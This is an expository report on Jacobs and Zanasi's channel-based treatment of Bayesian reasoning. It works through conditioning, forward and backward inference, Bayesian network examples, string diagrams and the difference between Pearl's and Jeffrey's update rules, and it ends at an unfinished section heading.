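# Jacobs and Zanasi's "The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning"

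## States, predicates, conditioning and channels

*The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) is a chapter by Bart Jacobs and Fabio Zanasi in the Cambridge volume *Foundations of Probabilistic Programming*. They use concepts from programming language theory to rebuild elementary Bayesian probability, the theory of how to revise probabilities given new evidence. The central concept is the channel, a function that returns a probability distribution instead of a single value.

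### Reading a program in two directions

Programming theorists read a program either forwards or backwards. Read forwards, a program takes the state of the computer's memory before the run to its state afterwards. Read backwards, it takes a condition on the result to a condition on the input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra built a calculus on the backward reading. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975), he wrote wp(S, R) for the "weakest pre-condition" of a program S and a desired outcome R, which is the condition satisfied by exactly those inputs from which S is guaranteed to finish with R true. In one of his examples, the desired outcome is that m equals the larger of two fixed numbers x and y, and the program is "m := x", which copies x into m. Replacing m with x in the desired outcome and simplifying gives the weakest pre-condition x ≥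 y.

Dexter Kozen extended both readings to programs that toss coins. *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2020) dates his forward version to 1979 and 1981 and his backward version to 1983 and 1985. In the forward reading, a program turns an input into a probability distribution over final memories. *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming* (Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen, 2020), the first chapter of the same Cambridge volume, develops this reading. In the backward reading, the condition on the result becomes a function with numerical values, and the precondition becomes that function's expected value after the run.

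For a program that runs one piece of code with probability p and another otherwise, the precondition is the average of the two pieces' preconditions, weighted by p and 1 − p. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin and runs "m := x" on heads and "m := y" on tails, with Dijkstra's aim as before. The two preconditions are x ≥ y and y ≥ x. Their average is 1 where x and y are equal and 1/2 everywhere else, because the coin picks the larger of two unequal numbers half the time. So a condition on the result that is either true or false has led to a condition on the input that is a matter of degree. The same happens with medical evidence below.

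Kozen also proved that the two readings agree. For any input and any numerical function on the results, running the program forwards and taking the function's expected value under the final distribution gives the same number as working backwards and evaluating the resulting function at the input. Bayesian reasoning also has two directions, from causes to their likely effects and from observed effects to their likely causes. Jacobs and Zanasi express these with the same pair of transformations.

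Jacobs and Zanasi use "state" to mean a probability distribution over configurations, and this report follows their usage from here on. In program verification, the word usually means a single configuration of the memory.

### States and predicates

A *state* on a set A consists of finitely many elements of A with probabilities that add up to 1. For instance, the probabilities 1/3 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c form a state on the set {a, b, c}. For a state ω, ω(a) is the probability of a.

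A *predicate* on A is a function p that gives each element a number p(a) from 0 to 1. Predicates express evidence. A predicate is *sharp* if its only values are 0 and 1, and it then amounts to an ordinary event, the set of elements where the value is 1. Any other predicate is *fuzzy*. Jacobs and Zanasi give the example of a predicate "evenish" on the faces of a die, which expresses the evidence of someone who is fairly certain that the number thrown is even. Its values on faces 1 to 6 are 1/5, 9/10, 1/10, 9/10, 1/10 and 4/5.

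These six values add up to 3, so "evenish" is not a state. A predicate grades each outcome separately, and its values need not add up to 1. On an infinite set, a predicate may even be non-zero everywhere, whereas a state is non-zero on only finitely many elements. The two are easy to confuse because a state, viewed only as a function into the numbers from 0 to 1, is also a predicate.

States and predicates also support different operations. States can be mixed, since half of one distribution plus half of another on the same set is again a distribution. Predicates have logical operations. The negation of p has the values 1 − p(a), and the conjunction of p and q, written p & q, has the values p(a)·q(a). A predicate can also be scaled by multiplying all its values by a number from 0 to 1. Negating a state does not generally give a state. For example, negating the probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6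 gives 2/3, 1/2 and 5/6, which add up to 2. States travel forwards along a channel and predicates travel backwards, as in the two readings of a program.

Jacobs and Zanasi write that states have an "ontological flavour" because they describe how things are, though in probabilistic form. Predicates play an "epistemological role" because they record how likely individual facts seem to an agent. The agent's view of the world may be incomplete or inconsistent, so a predicate's values need not add up to 1. In a footnote, they remark, half joking, that updating a state with a predicate then means adapting the facts to somebody's beliefs, which allows for "alternative facts".

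This gloss is less precise than the mathematics. A few pages earlier, "The Logical Essentials of Bayesian Reasoning" says that states "express knowledge of a certain configuration", and a prior distribution in Bayesian statistics is very often what someone believes before seeing any data. The definitions don't depend on settling this, but it matters when somebody is "70% sure" of an observation and has to decide whether that is a state or a predicate.

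### Validity and conditioning

The *validity* of a predicate p in a state ω is its expected value:

ω ⊨ p = Σ ω(a)·p(a), with the sum running over all a in A.

For a sharp predicate, validity is the ordinary probability of the event. In the state with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 on a, b and c, the event {a, c} has validity 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. In another state, with 1/4 on b and 3/4 on c, the same event has validity 3/4. Textbooks write Pr(E) and leave the distribution implicit, which is harmless as long as the distribution doesn't change. In a probabilistic program it changes at every step, so Jacobs and Zanasi always write it down.

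*Conditioning* updates a state with a predicate. Multiply each probability by the value of the predicate there, then divide by the validity so that the results add up to 1 again:

(ω|p)(a) = ω(a)·p(a) / (ω ⊨ p).

The new state ω|p, "ω given p", exists only when the validity is not zero. If the validity is zero, the evidence rules out every outcome to which ω gives positive probability, so no probability remains to be rescaled.

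Take a fair die, with 1/6 on every face, and the predicate "evenish". The validity is a sixth of the sum of the predicate's values, so 3/6 = 1/2. The update multiplies each 1/6 by the predicate's value and doubles the result:

| Face | Fair die | Value of "evenish" | Updated die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/15 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 9/10 | 3/10 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/10 | 1/30 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 9/10 | 3/10 |
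| 5 | 1/6 | 1/10 | 1/30 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 4/5 | 4/15 |

The even faces together now have probability 13/15, up from 1/2. The odd faces have the remaining 2/15, whereas conditioning on the sharp event "even" would have given them probability 0.

Two familiar laws hold for predicates in general. The first is the product rule:

(ω|p) ⊨ q = (ω ⊨ p & q) / (ω ⊨ p).

It follows by writing out the left-hand side, which is the sum of ω(a)·p(a)·q(a) divided by ω ⊨ p. And since p & q is the same predicate as q & p, one can apply the product rule a second time with the roles exchanged, which gives Bayes' rule:

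(ω|p) ⊨ q = ((ω|q) ⊨ p)·(ω ⊨ q) / (ω ⊨ p).

We can check this with the die. Let p be "evenish" and q the sharp event "even". Given q, the die is uniform on 2, 4 and 6, so the expected value of "evenish" is (9/10 + 9/10 + 4/5)/3 = 13/15. ω ⊨ q and ω ⊨ p are both 1/2, so they cancel and leave 13/15, the same figure found earlier by adding the updated probabilities of the even faces.

The textbook's conditional probability is the case where both predicates are sharp. For events D and E, the conjunction D & E is their intersection, and the product rule turns into the usual definition:

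Pr(E | D) = Pr(E ∩ D) / Pr(D) = (ω ⊨ E & D) / (ω ⊨ D) = ω|D ⊨ E.

The last expression means the validity of E in the state ω|D. Jacobs and Zanasi think this notation is better than the traditional Pr(E | D) because it shows that D changes the distribution and that E is then evaluated in the changed distribution. Next to Pr(E), the traditional notation looks as if the bar combined two events into a new event "E | D" whose probability one then takes.

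Rescaling a predicate does not change the update. For any r above 0, ω|(r·p) = ω|p, because the factor r appears in both the numerator and the validity and cancels. Halving every value of "evenish", for example, lowers its validity to 1/4 but leaves the updated distribution of the die unchanged. The update therefore depends only on the ratios between the predicate's values on different outcomes. This is also a better reason than the philosophical one for not requiring a predicate's values to sum to 1, since on a finite set we could rescale any non-zero predicate to meet that requirement without changing any update.

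The other property is that successive updates equal one update with the product of the predicates: (ω|p)|q = ω|(p & q). The first update divides by the validity of p in ω, and this factor cancels when the second update rescales. Because multiplication is commutative, the order of the updates does not affect the result.

Conditioning twice on the same event is the same as conditioning once, because p & p squares the values of p, and 0 and 1 are their own squares. A fuzzy predicate has at least one value strictly between 0 and 1, so p & p differs from p and a second update can change the result. Updating the fair die once with "evenish" leaves the odd faces with a total probability of 2/15, about 13%. A second update with the same predicate reduces it to less than 3%. This is right if the second report is an independent observation, but the formula is the same if that report only repeats the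 first, and then the evidence is counted twice.

### Channels

A *channel* c from a set A to a set B is a function that sends each element a of A to a state c(a) on B. The number c(a)(b) is the probability of b given a, so a channel is a family of conditional probabilities. When A and B are finite, it is a table or matrix with one column for each a, and each column adds up to 1. *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs* (2020) recounts that Kozen modelled probabilistic programs similarly, as functions from starting configurations to discrete distributions over final ones. However, a program with a loop may run forever, so the probabilities of its final results may add up to less than 1, whereas the probabilities in each state c(a) of a channel always add up to 1.

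States and predicates are both special channels. A state on A is a channel into A from a one-element set, whose only element it sends to the state. A predicate p on A is a channel from A to {0, 1}, which sends a to the distribution with p(a) on 1 and 1 − p(a) on 0. An ordinary function f is also a channel, which gives f(a) probability 1. This includes random variables, since they are functions on the sample space. Jacobs and Zanasi define conditioning directly, by the formula above, rather than as the action of a channel, so the claim to derive everything from one notion holds for conditioning only on a generous reading.

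Each channel c from A to B acts in two directions. *State transformation* pushes a state ω on A forward to a state on B:

(c ≫ ω)(b) = Σ ω(a)·c(a)(b), with the sum over all a in A.

*Predicate transformation* pulls a predicate q on B back to a predicate on A:

(c ≪ q)(a) = Σ c(a)(b)·q(b), with the sum over all b in B.

The first formula averages the distributions c(a), weighted by how likely each a is. The second gives the expected value of q starting from each a, as Kozen's preconditions do.

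### Blood pressure and disease

Jacobs and Zanasi's worked example is a population in which 1/8 have low blood pressure, 1/2 medium and 3/8 high. This distribution is the state β. A disease affects 5% of people with low pressure, 10% with medium and 15% with high. These rates define a channel s from blood pressures to the set {disease, no disease}. For instance, s sends "low" to the distribution with 0.05 on disease and 0.95 on no disease.

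How common is the disease overall? That is a question about effects, so push β forward:

(s ≫ β)(disease) = 1/8·1/20 + 1/2·1/10 + 3/8·3/20 = 9/80.

So 11.25% of the population have the disease, and the remaining 71/80 do not.

What is the likely blood pressure of someone without the disease? Now the evidence concerns the output of the channel, and the state to be updated sits at its input, so the two cannot meet until one of them moves. Pull the evidence back. "No disease" is a sharp predicate, with the value 0 on disease and 1 on no disease. Its transform along s has the values 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85 on low, medium and high, which are simply the chances of being healthy at each level. Conditioning β on this new predicate takes three products and their sum:

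| Blood pressure | Prior β | Pulled-back evidence | Product | Given no disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/8 | 19/20 | 19/160 | 19/142 ≈ 0.134 |
| Medium | 1/2 | 9/10 | 72/160 | 36/71 ≈ 0.507 |
| High | 3/8 | 17/20 | 51/160 | 51/142 ≈ 0.359 |

The products add up to 142/160 = 71/80, and dividing by that number gives the last column. Low pressure becomes slightly more likely and high pressure slightly less likely. The shift is small because most people at every pressure level are healthy. Conditioning on the disease instead causes a larger shift. The same calculation then gives 1/18, 4/9 and 1/2, and the probability of low pressure falls by more than half.

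The example also shows why the theory needs fuzzy predicates. The evidence "this person does not have the disease" is sharp, but transforming it along the channel gives a predicate with values 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85. In general, when q is an event, (c ≪ q)(a) is the probability that c leads from a into that event. This is 0 or 1 for every a only if the channel leaves no uncertainty about whether q occurs. Ordinary functions always meet this condition, which is why textbook probability can handle random variables using only events, but most channels of interest do not. Treating the evidence, as seen from the causes, as an object in its own right therefore requires predicates with values between 0 and 1.

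Conversely, every fuzzy predicate is a sharp one pulled back along some channel. If a fuzzy predicate p is treated as a channel into {0, 1}, as described above, pulling back the event "the output is 1" gives p itself. One could therefore avoid fuzzy evidence by adding a two-valued variable for each piece of it. Jacobs and Zanasi suspect that this is one reason fuzzy predicates are uncommon in Bayesian probability, but they find it impractical to extend a model every time such evidence turns up.

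### Why the two directions agree

The number 71/80 appeared twice in the example, first as the predicted share of healthy people and then as the validity of the pulled-back evidence. This is no coincidence. For any channel c from A to B, state ω on A and predicate q on B,

(c ≫ ω) ⊨ q = ω ⊨ (c ≪ q).

The proof consists of writing out the left-hand side and changing the order of the sums:

(c ≫ ω) ⊨ q = Σ_b (Σ_a ω(a)·c(a)(b))·q(b)

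= Σ_a ω(a)·(Σ_b c(a)(b)·q(b)) = ω ⊨ (c ≪ q).

The proof is even shorter with matrices. If the state is a column, the channel a matrix M and the predicate a row, then pushing forward multiplies M by the column and pulling back multiplies the row by M. The equality holds because matrix multiplication is associative. (The chapter's printed matrix for the prior β wrongly begins with 3/8 instead of 1/8.) Kozen's theorem about programs is closely related, but it starts from a single input rather than a distribution over inputs, and it allows functions with values above 1.

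Jacobs and Zanasi combine conditioning with the two transformations to define reasoning along a channel in either direction. *Forward inference*, also called prediction or causal reasoning, updates the state and then pushes it along the channel: c ≫ (ω|p). *Backward inference*, also called explanation or evidential reasoning, pulls the evidence back along the channel and then updates the state with it: ω|(c ≪ q). The earlier example of a healthy person's blood pressure used backward inference.

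For a forward inference with the same numbers, suppose a measurement has ruled out low pressure. Conditioning β on "medium or high" gives probability 4/7 to medium and 3/7 to high. Pushing the conditioned state along s gives a disease probability of 4/7·1/10 + 3/7·3/20 = 17/140, or about 12.1%, up from 11.25%.

In backward inference, the update divides by ω ⊨ (c ≪ q), which equals (c ≫ ω) ⊨ q, the predicted validity of the evidence before it is observed. When q is a single observed outcome b, the updated probability of a is ω(a)·c(a)(b) / (c ≫ ω)(b). This is the textbook form of Bayes' theorem, the prior times the likelihood divided by the overall probability of the observation. A channel need not be "causal", since it is defined only as a distribution on B for each element of A. The formulas work just as well for a channel from symptoms to diseases, and whoever draws the model decides whether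 the direction of a channel is also the direction of causation.

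## Bayesian networks as composed channels

The blood-pressure example needed one state and one channel. A *Bayesian network* describes a larger model as a graph with a node for each variable. An arrow from one node to another means that the second variable's probabilities may depend on the first, and the arrows never form a cycle. A node's *parents* are the nodes with arrows into it. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

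Jacobs and Zanasi treat each of these tables as a channel, from combinations of the parents' values to the node's own values. A node without parents has just one distribution, so it is a state. To build the network they compose the channels in two ways. In sequence, a channel f from A to B and a channel g from B to C give g ∘ f, which sends a to g ≫ f(a). For matrices this is multiplication. In parallel, f ⊗ h runs two channels side by side on a pair of inputs and multiplies the probabilities:

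(f ⊗ h)(a, x)(b, y) = f(a)(b)·h(x)(y).

The same operation turns two states ω and ρ into a *joint state* ω ⊗ ρ, a state on pairs of values. The two variables are independent in a joint state of this form.

### The student network

The chapter's main example comes from Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman's textbook *Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2009). A student's grade depends on the difficulty of a test and on the student's intelligence. The student's SAT score depends only on intelligence, and the strength of a recommendation letter depends only on the grade. The test is hard with probability 0.4 (the state ωD) and the student is highly intelligent with probability 0.3 (the state ωI). The grade channel cG is this table:

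| Test | Intelligence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Easy | High | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Hard | Low | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Hard | High | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The SAT channel cS gives a high score with probability 0.05 at low intelligence and 0.8 at high intelligence. The letter channel cL gives a strong letter with probability 0.9 after an A, 0.6 after a B and 0.01 after a C.

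How likely is a strong letter before any evidence comes in? Push the two initial states forward through the network:

cL ≫ (cG ≫ (ωD ⊗ ωI)).

The inner transformation gives the grades A, B and C probabilities of 0.362, 0.2884 and 0.3496. The outer one then gives a strong letter a probability of 0.362·0.9 + 0.2884·0.6 + 0.3496·0.01 ≈ 0.502.

Now suppose the student gets a C. Backward inference along cG updates the joint state ωD ⊗ ωI, but the question is only about intelligence. *Marginalisation* drops a variable from a joint state by summing over its values. M1 keeps the first variable and M2 the second, so the answer is

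M2((ωD ⊗ ωI)|(cG ≪ C)).

The pulled-back predicate is just the last column of the grade table, and the update goes as follows:

| Test, intelligence | Before | Chance of a C | Product | After a C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, low | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.126 | 0.360 |
| Easy, high | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.0036 | 0.010 |
| Hard, low | 0.28 | 0.7 | 0.196 | 0.561 |
| Hard, high | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 0.069 |

Adding the two rows for high intelligence gives 0.079, down from 0.3.

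If the same student also has a high SAT score, one more update is enough:

M2((ωD ⊗ ωI)|(cG ≪ C))|(cS ≪ high).

The new predicate is 0.05 on low intelligence and 0.8 on high intelligence, so it multiplies the odds of high intelligence by 16. Those odds were 3 to 35 after the C and are now 48 to 35, a probability of 0.578. Jacobs and Zanasi also write this answer with the SAT update first, which gives the same result because the order of updates doesn't matter.

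### Evidence can make independent variables dependent

Difficulty and intelligence are independent at first, but not after conditioning on a grade of C. A joint state on two two-valued variables, with probabilities r1, r2, r3 and r4 in the order of the table, is the product of its marginals exactly when r1·r4 = r2·r3. Before conditioning, 0.42·0.12 and 0.18·0.28 are both 0.0504. Afterwards, the four probabilities are 12600, 360, 19600 and 2400 over 34960, and multiplying the numerators gives about 30.2 million for r1·r4 and about 7.1 million for r2·r3.

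The chapter mistakenly prints 36 instead of 360 in these fractions, and consequently 34636 as the denominator. The conclusion holds with either set of fractions. The marginals that Jacobs and Zanasi report for the same question, 0.0789 for high intelligence and 0.629 for a hard test, match the corrected fractions, not the printed ones.

If the test was easy, a student with a C is highly intelligent with probability 360/12960, or about 3%. If it was hard, the probability is 2400/22000, or about 11%, because a hard test partly explains the grade. Once the grade is known, evidence about intelligence is therefore also evidence about difficulty. The high SAT score raises the probability that the test was hard from 0.629 to 0.76, even though the SAT is unrelated to that test.

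### String diagrams

Jacobs and Zanasi also draw networks as *string diagrams*, which run from bottom to top. Boxes represent channels, wires represent variables and triangles represent states. A string diagram looks much like the usual network graph, but it is a formal expression, and one can calculate with it by replacing parts with equal parts.

Bayesian network graphs and string diagrams differ mainly in how they treat a variable that several others depend on. In the student network, two arrows leave the intelligence node. Both carry the same value, one to the grade and one to the SAT score, rather than two components of a joint state. The graph leaves this copying implicit. In the string diagram, one wire leaves the intelligence state and an explicit copy node splits it in two. String diagrams also have a symbol for discarding a wire, and discarding one output of a joint state is marginalisation.

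Applying a channel and then copying its output is generally different from copying its input and applying the channel to each copy. For example, tossing a fair coin and copying the result gives two results that always agree, whereas tossing two fair coins gives results that differ half the time. The two orders are equivalent only for deterministic channels. Discarding a channel's output is the same as discarding its input, because the probabilities in every column of its matrix add up to 1. Copying a wire and then discarding one copy leaves a plain wire.

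These rules simplify the question about the letter. The diagram of the whole network has the letter and the SAT score as outputs. Discarding the SAT wire removes the SAT box and moves the discard down to one copy of the intelligence wire. That copy then disappears too. The grade box, the letter box and the two initial states remain, and together they form the expression written out above.

To get the joint state of all five variables, Jacobs and Zanasi add a copy node after difficulty, intelligence and grade, so that each of these values is also an output of the diagram.

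### From a joint state to a network

The joint state of the student network has 2·2·3·2·2 = 48 probabilities, of which 47 are free because they all add up to 1. The network's tables need only 15 numbers: one each for difficulty and intelligence, eight for the grade, two for the SAT score and three for the letter. The gap widens quickly as the number of variables grows. The joint state of 30 two-valued variables has more than a billion free numbers, but if no variable has more than three parents, the tables need at most 240.

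*Disintegration* is the step from a joint state towards such tables. Given a joint state σ on X and Y, it extracts the channel

c(x)(y) = σ(x, y) / M1(σ)(x).

The value c(x)(y) is the conditional probability of y given x. The first marginal M1(σ) and the channel c together determine the joint distribution σ, since σ(x, y) = M1(σ)(x)·c(x)(y).

Cho and Jacobs (2017), in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams*, apply this to a textbook table of 14 days, recording each day's weather and whether people played outside. They treat the table as a joint state in which each row has probability 1/14. Disintegration from "play" to "outlook" then amounts to counting. Of the nine days with play, two were sunny, four overcast and three rainy, so the channel sends "yes" to the probabilities 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9. They extract channels for temperature, humidity and wind in the same way, combine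 the four by assuming the features are independent given whether people played, and reason backwards from the weather to play. For a sunny, cool, humid and windy day, the probability of play is 0.205, the same as in the textbook.

With more than two variables, one can repeat the step by splitting off difficulty, then extracting intelligence given difficulty, the grade given both, the SAT score given all three, and finally the letter given all four. The five resulting tables have 1, 2, 8, 12 and 24 free numbers, which again total 47, so repetition alone does not reduce the count. The tables can be made smaller because the SAT score depends only on intelligence, the letter depends only on the grade, and intelligence does not depend on difficulty.

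X and Y are *conditionally independent* given Z if the channel from Z to pairs (x, y) splits into two channels, c1 from Z to X and c2 from Z to Y, each acting on its own copy of z. In ordinary notation, Pr(x, y | z) = Pr(x | z)·Pr(y | z) wherever Pr(z) is not zero. The channels c1 and c2 can also be obtained from the marginals on X and Z and on Y and Z. (The chapter mistakenly gives the marginal on X and Y, which doesn't include Z.) Cho and Jacobs prove the standard rules for conditional independence using only diagrams. One rule is that if X is independent of the pair (Y, Z) given W, then X is independent of Y given W.

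Building the network still requires choosing an order for the variables and which arrows to include. In *Lower and Upper Conditioning in Quantum Bayesian Theory*, Jacobs (2018) says that he does not address how to turn a joint state into a graph.

### Two ways to compute the same answer

When a joint state and a network describe the same model, one can do inference in either. To use evidence p about X on the joint state, one first turns it into a predicate on pairs by *weakening*, which ignores the new variable: p ⊗ 1 gives the pair (x, y) the value p(x). One then conditions the joint state on this predicate and marginalises to Y. Jacobs and Zanasi call this *crossover inference*, because evidence about one variable crosses over to another through the dependence in the joint state. They call the alternative *transformer inference*, which applies the forward and backward transformations along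 the network's channels.

Their main theorem, number 9.16 in the chapter, is that the two agree. For a joint state σ with extracted channel c, and predicates p on X and q on Y,

M2(σ|(p ⊗ 1)) = c ≫ (M1(σ)|p),

M1(σ|(1 ⊗ q)) = M1(σ)|(c ≪ q).

The left-hand sides are crossover inference. On the right are forward inference in the first line and backward inference in the second.

The forward case takes a few lines to prove. Write out the right-hand side at a value y and insert the definitions of c and of conditioning:

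(c ≫ (M1(σ)|p))(y) = Σ_x [σ(x, y) / M1(σ)(x)] · [M1(σ)(x)·p(x) / (M1(σ) ⊨ p)].

The factor M1(σ)(x) cancels. The remaining denominator, M1(σ) ⊨ p, equals σ ⊨ (p ⊗ 1), since ignoring Y in the state gives the same expected value as ignoring it in the predicate. This leaves

Σ_x σ(x, y)·p(x) / (σ ⊨ (p ⊗ 1)),

which is the joint state conditioned on p ⊗ 1, summed over x. That is the left-hand side. The backward case works the same way, with the sum over y.

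A small example from Jacobs's paper on quantum conditioning shows both calculations. In his model, 30% of people smoke, and 95% of smokers and 25% of non-smokers have an ashtray at home. Smokers develop cancer with probability 0.4 and non-smokers with probability 0.05. The task is to find the probability of cancer in someone who has an ashtray.

The joint state has eight entries. Crossover inference keeps the four with an ashtray, which add up to 0.46. The two of these that also have cancer add up to 0.12275, so the probability of cancer given an ashtray is 0.12275/0.46 ≈ 0.267, up from 0.155 without the evidence. Transformer inference pulls "ashtray" back to smoking, where its values are 0.95 for smoking and 0.25 for not smoking. The update raises the probability of smoking from 0.3 to 0.62, and pushing this forward along the cancer channel gives 0.267 again.

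Jacobs and Zanasi say that the equivalence is "widely known at some implicit level" and claim only the explicit formulation. Mathematically, it adds little to the definition of conditional probability. It is useful because it guarantees that someone who stores only the small tables loses nothing when reasoning with them. Jacobs makes this point too, and adds that accounts of Bayesian networks usually leave it unstated.

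### How far transformer inference scales

Jacobs and Zanasi write that crossover inference works for small examples but "does not scale to larger networks", where they prefer transformer inference. Crossover inference scales poorly because each additional two-valued variable doubles the size of the joint state. Transformer inference can also involve large joint states, since pushing states through a network still creates joint states on several variables.

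Jacobs (2018), in *A Channel-based Exact Inference Algorithm for Bayesian Networks*, implemented the method and measured its performance. The algorithm first "stretches" the network into a single chain of channels, adding each node after its parents and copying values that later nodes will need. It then finds where the queried variable first appears in the chain. It pushes the state forward from the start of the chain to that point, conditioning on any evidence along the way. It also pulls predicates back from the end of the chain to the same point, multiplying in any evidence it meets. Finally, it conditions the state on the resulting predicate and marginalises.

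The same network allows many chains, and a piece of evidence may come before the variable of interest in one chain and after it in another. Jacobs proves that the answer is the same either way, but the amount of computation can differ greatly. It depends on the chain's *width*, the largest number of combinations of values the chain carries at any point. For Child, a standard medical test network with 20 nodes, a hundred random stretchings had widths from 2,592 to 116,640. The program therefore tries many orders and keeps the one with the smallest width. It also removes nodes that cannot affect the answer, for the same reason that the SAT box could be removed above.

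In April 2018 Jacobs compared his prototype with variable elimination, a standard method that sums out one variable at a time, as implemented in the Python library pgmpy:

| Network | Nodes | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 18 | No noticeable difference |
| Child | 20 | 230 | Prototype about 10 times faster |
| Insurance | 27 | 984 | Prototype often took about a second; pgmpy was typically hundreds or thousands of times slower |
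| Hailfinder | – | 2,656 | Prototype ran out of memory on a machine with 3 TiB |

He warns that the timings are only an indication, since they vary from run to run for both programs and he tested no other implementation. A large speed-up over one library may be mostly due to how that library orders its eliminations. The Hailfinder failure is more informative because it shows that exact inference still takes a lot of computation when the chain is wide, even though working with channels avoids the full joint state.

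### Zero probabilities and rescaling

The formula for disintegration divides by M1(σ)(x), so it is undefined where that marginal is zero. The chapter doesn't mention this. Cho and Jacobs let c(x) be any state for such an x. Theorem 9.16 still holds, because conditioning cannot give positive probability to an x that had none, so the arbitrary entries drop out of the sums. These entries do matter if someone reuses the channel with a different prior. For example, if every test at a school was easy, its data contain no information about grades on hard tests, but a channel extracted from that data would still include some distribution for them.

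The other difficulty is that one cannot in general rescale the parts of a diagram separately and then compose them. For example, a fair choice between a and b might be followed by evidence with the value 1 on a and 1/4 on b. Multiplying gives 1/2 and 1/8, and rescaling at the end gives 4/5 and 1/5. The evidence can also be treated as a separate step that always lets a through and lets b through a quarter of the time. If one rescales that step first, it lets both through with certainty, so the evidence has no effect and the result is 1/2 and 1/2.

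*Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* (Jacobs, Széles and Stein, 2025) deals with both problems by using *subdistributions*, whose probabilities add up to at most 1. Rescaling divides a subdistribution by its total, except that the zero subdistribution stays zero. Conditioning on something impossible therefore gives zero, and no arbitrary entries are needed. In the paper's string diagrams, a shaded box marks the part to be rescaled. Rules govern what can move out of a box, and a new rule introduced in the paper removes a box altogether.

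In one of Jacobs and Zanasi's examples, a short program tosses three fair coins X, Y and Z with results 0 or 1, then sets A to "X or Z" and B to "Y or Z". A and B are dependent, since they are both 1 with probability 5/8, while independence would require 3/4·3/4 = 9/16. Jacobs and Zanasi aim to show that A and B are independent given Z.

To show that A and B are conditionally independent given Z, we draw the program as a diagram, discard the outputs X and Y, and bend the output wire of Z into an input. The bent wire means "condition on Z having this value", so the whole diagram goes into a shaded box. Everything that turns Z into A and B is a proper channel, which never changes the total probability, so it can move out of the box. Only the coin Z and the condition that it equals the input remain inside. Given that condition, the value of Z is the input, and the removal rule replaces the box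 with a plain wire. The final diagram has exactly the form that defines conditional independence, since the input splits into two copies, one of which combines with coin X to produce A while the other combines with coin Y to produce B.

The removal rule requires *full support*, meaning that the coin must give every value positive probability. If Z always came up 1, the input 0 would contradict the program. The shaded box would then correctly give probability zero, whereas a plain wire would pass the 0 along.

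Jacobs and colleagues also apply the rules to part of the Child network. From two pieces of evidence, with two and three possible values, they derive one channel to the oxygen level in the lower body. The channel gives the oxygen distribution for each of the six combinations of evidence, and they checked it against six separate queries in pgmpy. The first piece of evidence shifts the probability of the lowest oxygen level from about 0.36 to about 0.51, and the second hardly changes it. They did the rewriting by hand and leave automating it to future work. The method so far covers only discrete probability. One of its assumptions fails for continuous variables, where, as Cho and Jacobs point out, a disintegration may not exist.

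## Uncertain evidence and the choice between Pearl's and Jeffrey's rules

The evidence in the student network was always certain, such as the student having a C or a high SAT score. Jacobs and Zanasi also take up an example from David Barber's textbook *Bayesian Reasoning and Machine Learning* (2012) in which the evidence is uncertain, and their answer differs from the textbook's.

A house has a burglar alarm. A burglary has probability 0.01 and an earthquake 0.000001, independently of each other. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9999 if both happen, 0.99 if only one does and 0.0001 if neither does, so the overall probability of an alarm is almost exactly 0.01. If it is certain that the alarm sounded, the probability of a burglary is 0.990. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability of a burglary falls back to 0.010, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Barber and the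 chapter both give these two figures.

Barber then asks the reader to imagine being "only 70% sure" of having heard the alarm. Jacobs and Zanasi put the resulting probability of a burglary at 2.3%, while Barber puts it at 69.3%.

### The two calculations

Jacobs and Zanasi turn the sentence into a predicate q, with the value 0.7 on "alarm" and 0.3 on "no alarm", and apply backward inference. This is *Pearl's rule*, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who described it as adding an extra node to the network. Pulled back along the alarm channel, q has the value 0.99·0.7 + 0.01·0.3 = 0.696 for a burglary alone, and 0.0001·0.7 + 0.9999·0.3 = 0.30004 if nothing has happened. Earthquakes are so rare that we can leave them out here without changing the result noticeably:

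| | Prior | Pulled-back evidence | Product | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.00696 | 0.0229 |
| No burglary | 0.99 | 0.30004 | 0.29704 | 0.9771 |

Barber treats the same two numbers as a state, in which the alarm has sounded with probability 0.7. He does an ordinary update for each possibility and averages the results. The probability of a burglary is 0.990 given an alarm and 0.0001 given no alarm, so the answer is

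0.7·0.990 + 0.3·0.0001 = 0.693.

*Jeffrey's rule* is named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jacobs (2019) expresses it with channels in *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*. Given a prior σ and a channel c, the *inverted channel* c† sends each outcome y to the prior updated with y, so it runs from effects back to causes. Jeffrey's rule pushes a new state ρ on the outcomes forward along c†, giving c† ≫ ρ. The inverted channel exists only if every outcome had positive probability beforehand.

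### Why the answers are so far apart

Both rules can be written as averages of the same two numbers, 0.990 and 0.0001, and only the weights differ. Jacobs proves that

σ|(c ≪ q) = c† ≫ ((c ≫ σ)|q).

Pearl's rule first predicts the alarm, then conditions that prediction on q, and then proceeds as Jeffrey's rule does. The predicted odds of an alarm are 1 to 99. Rescaling a predicate doesn't change the result of conditioning, so only the ratio 7:3 matters, and multiplying the odds by it gives 7 to 297. Belief in the alarm therefore rises only from 1% to about 2.3%, and belief in a burglary rises accordingly. Under Jeffrey's rule, belief in the alarm becomes 70%.

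One can also translate in the other direction. Moving the odds of an alarm from 1:99 to 7:3 multiplies them by 231, so Pearl's rule gives Barber's answer for a predicate with the ratio 231:1. The two rules agree whenever the prior prediction is uniform, but here it is very far from uniform.

### What "70% sure" can mean

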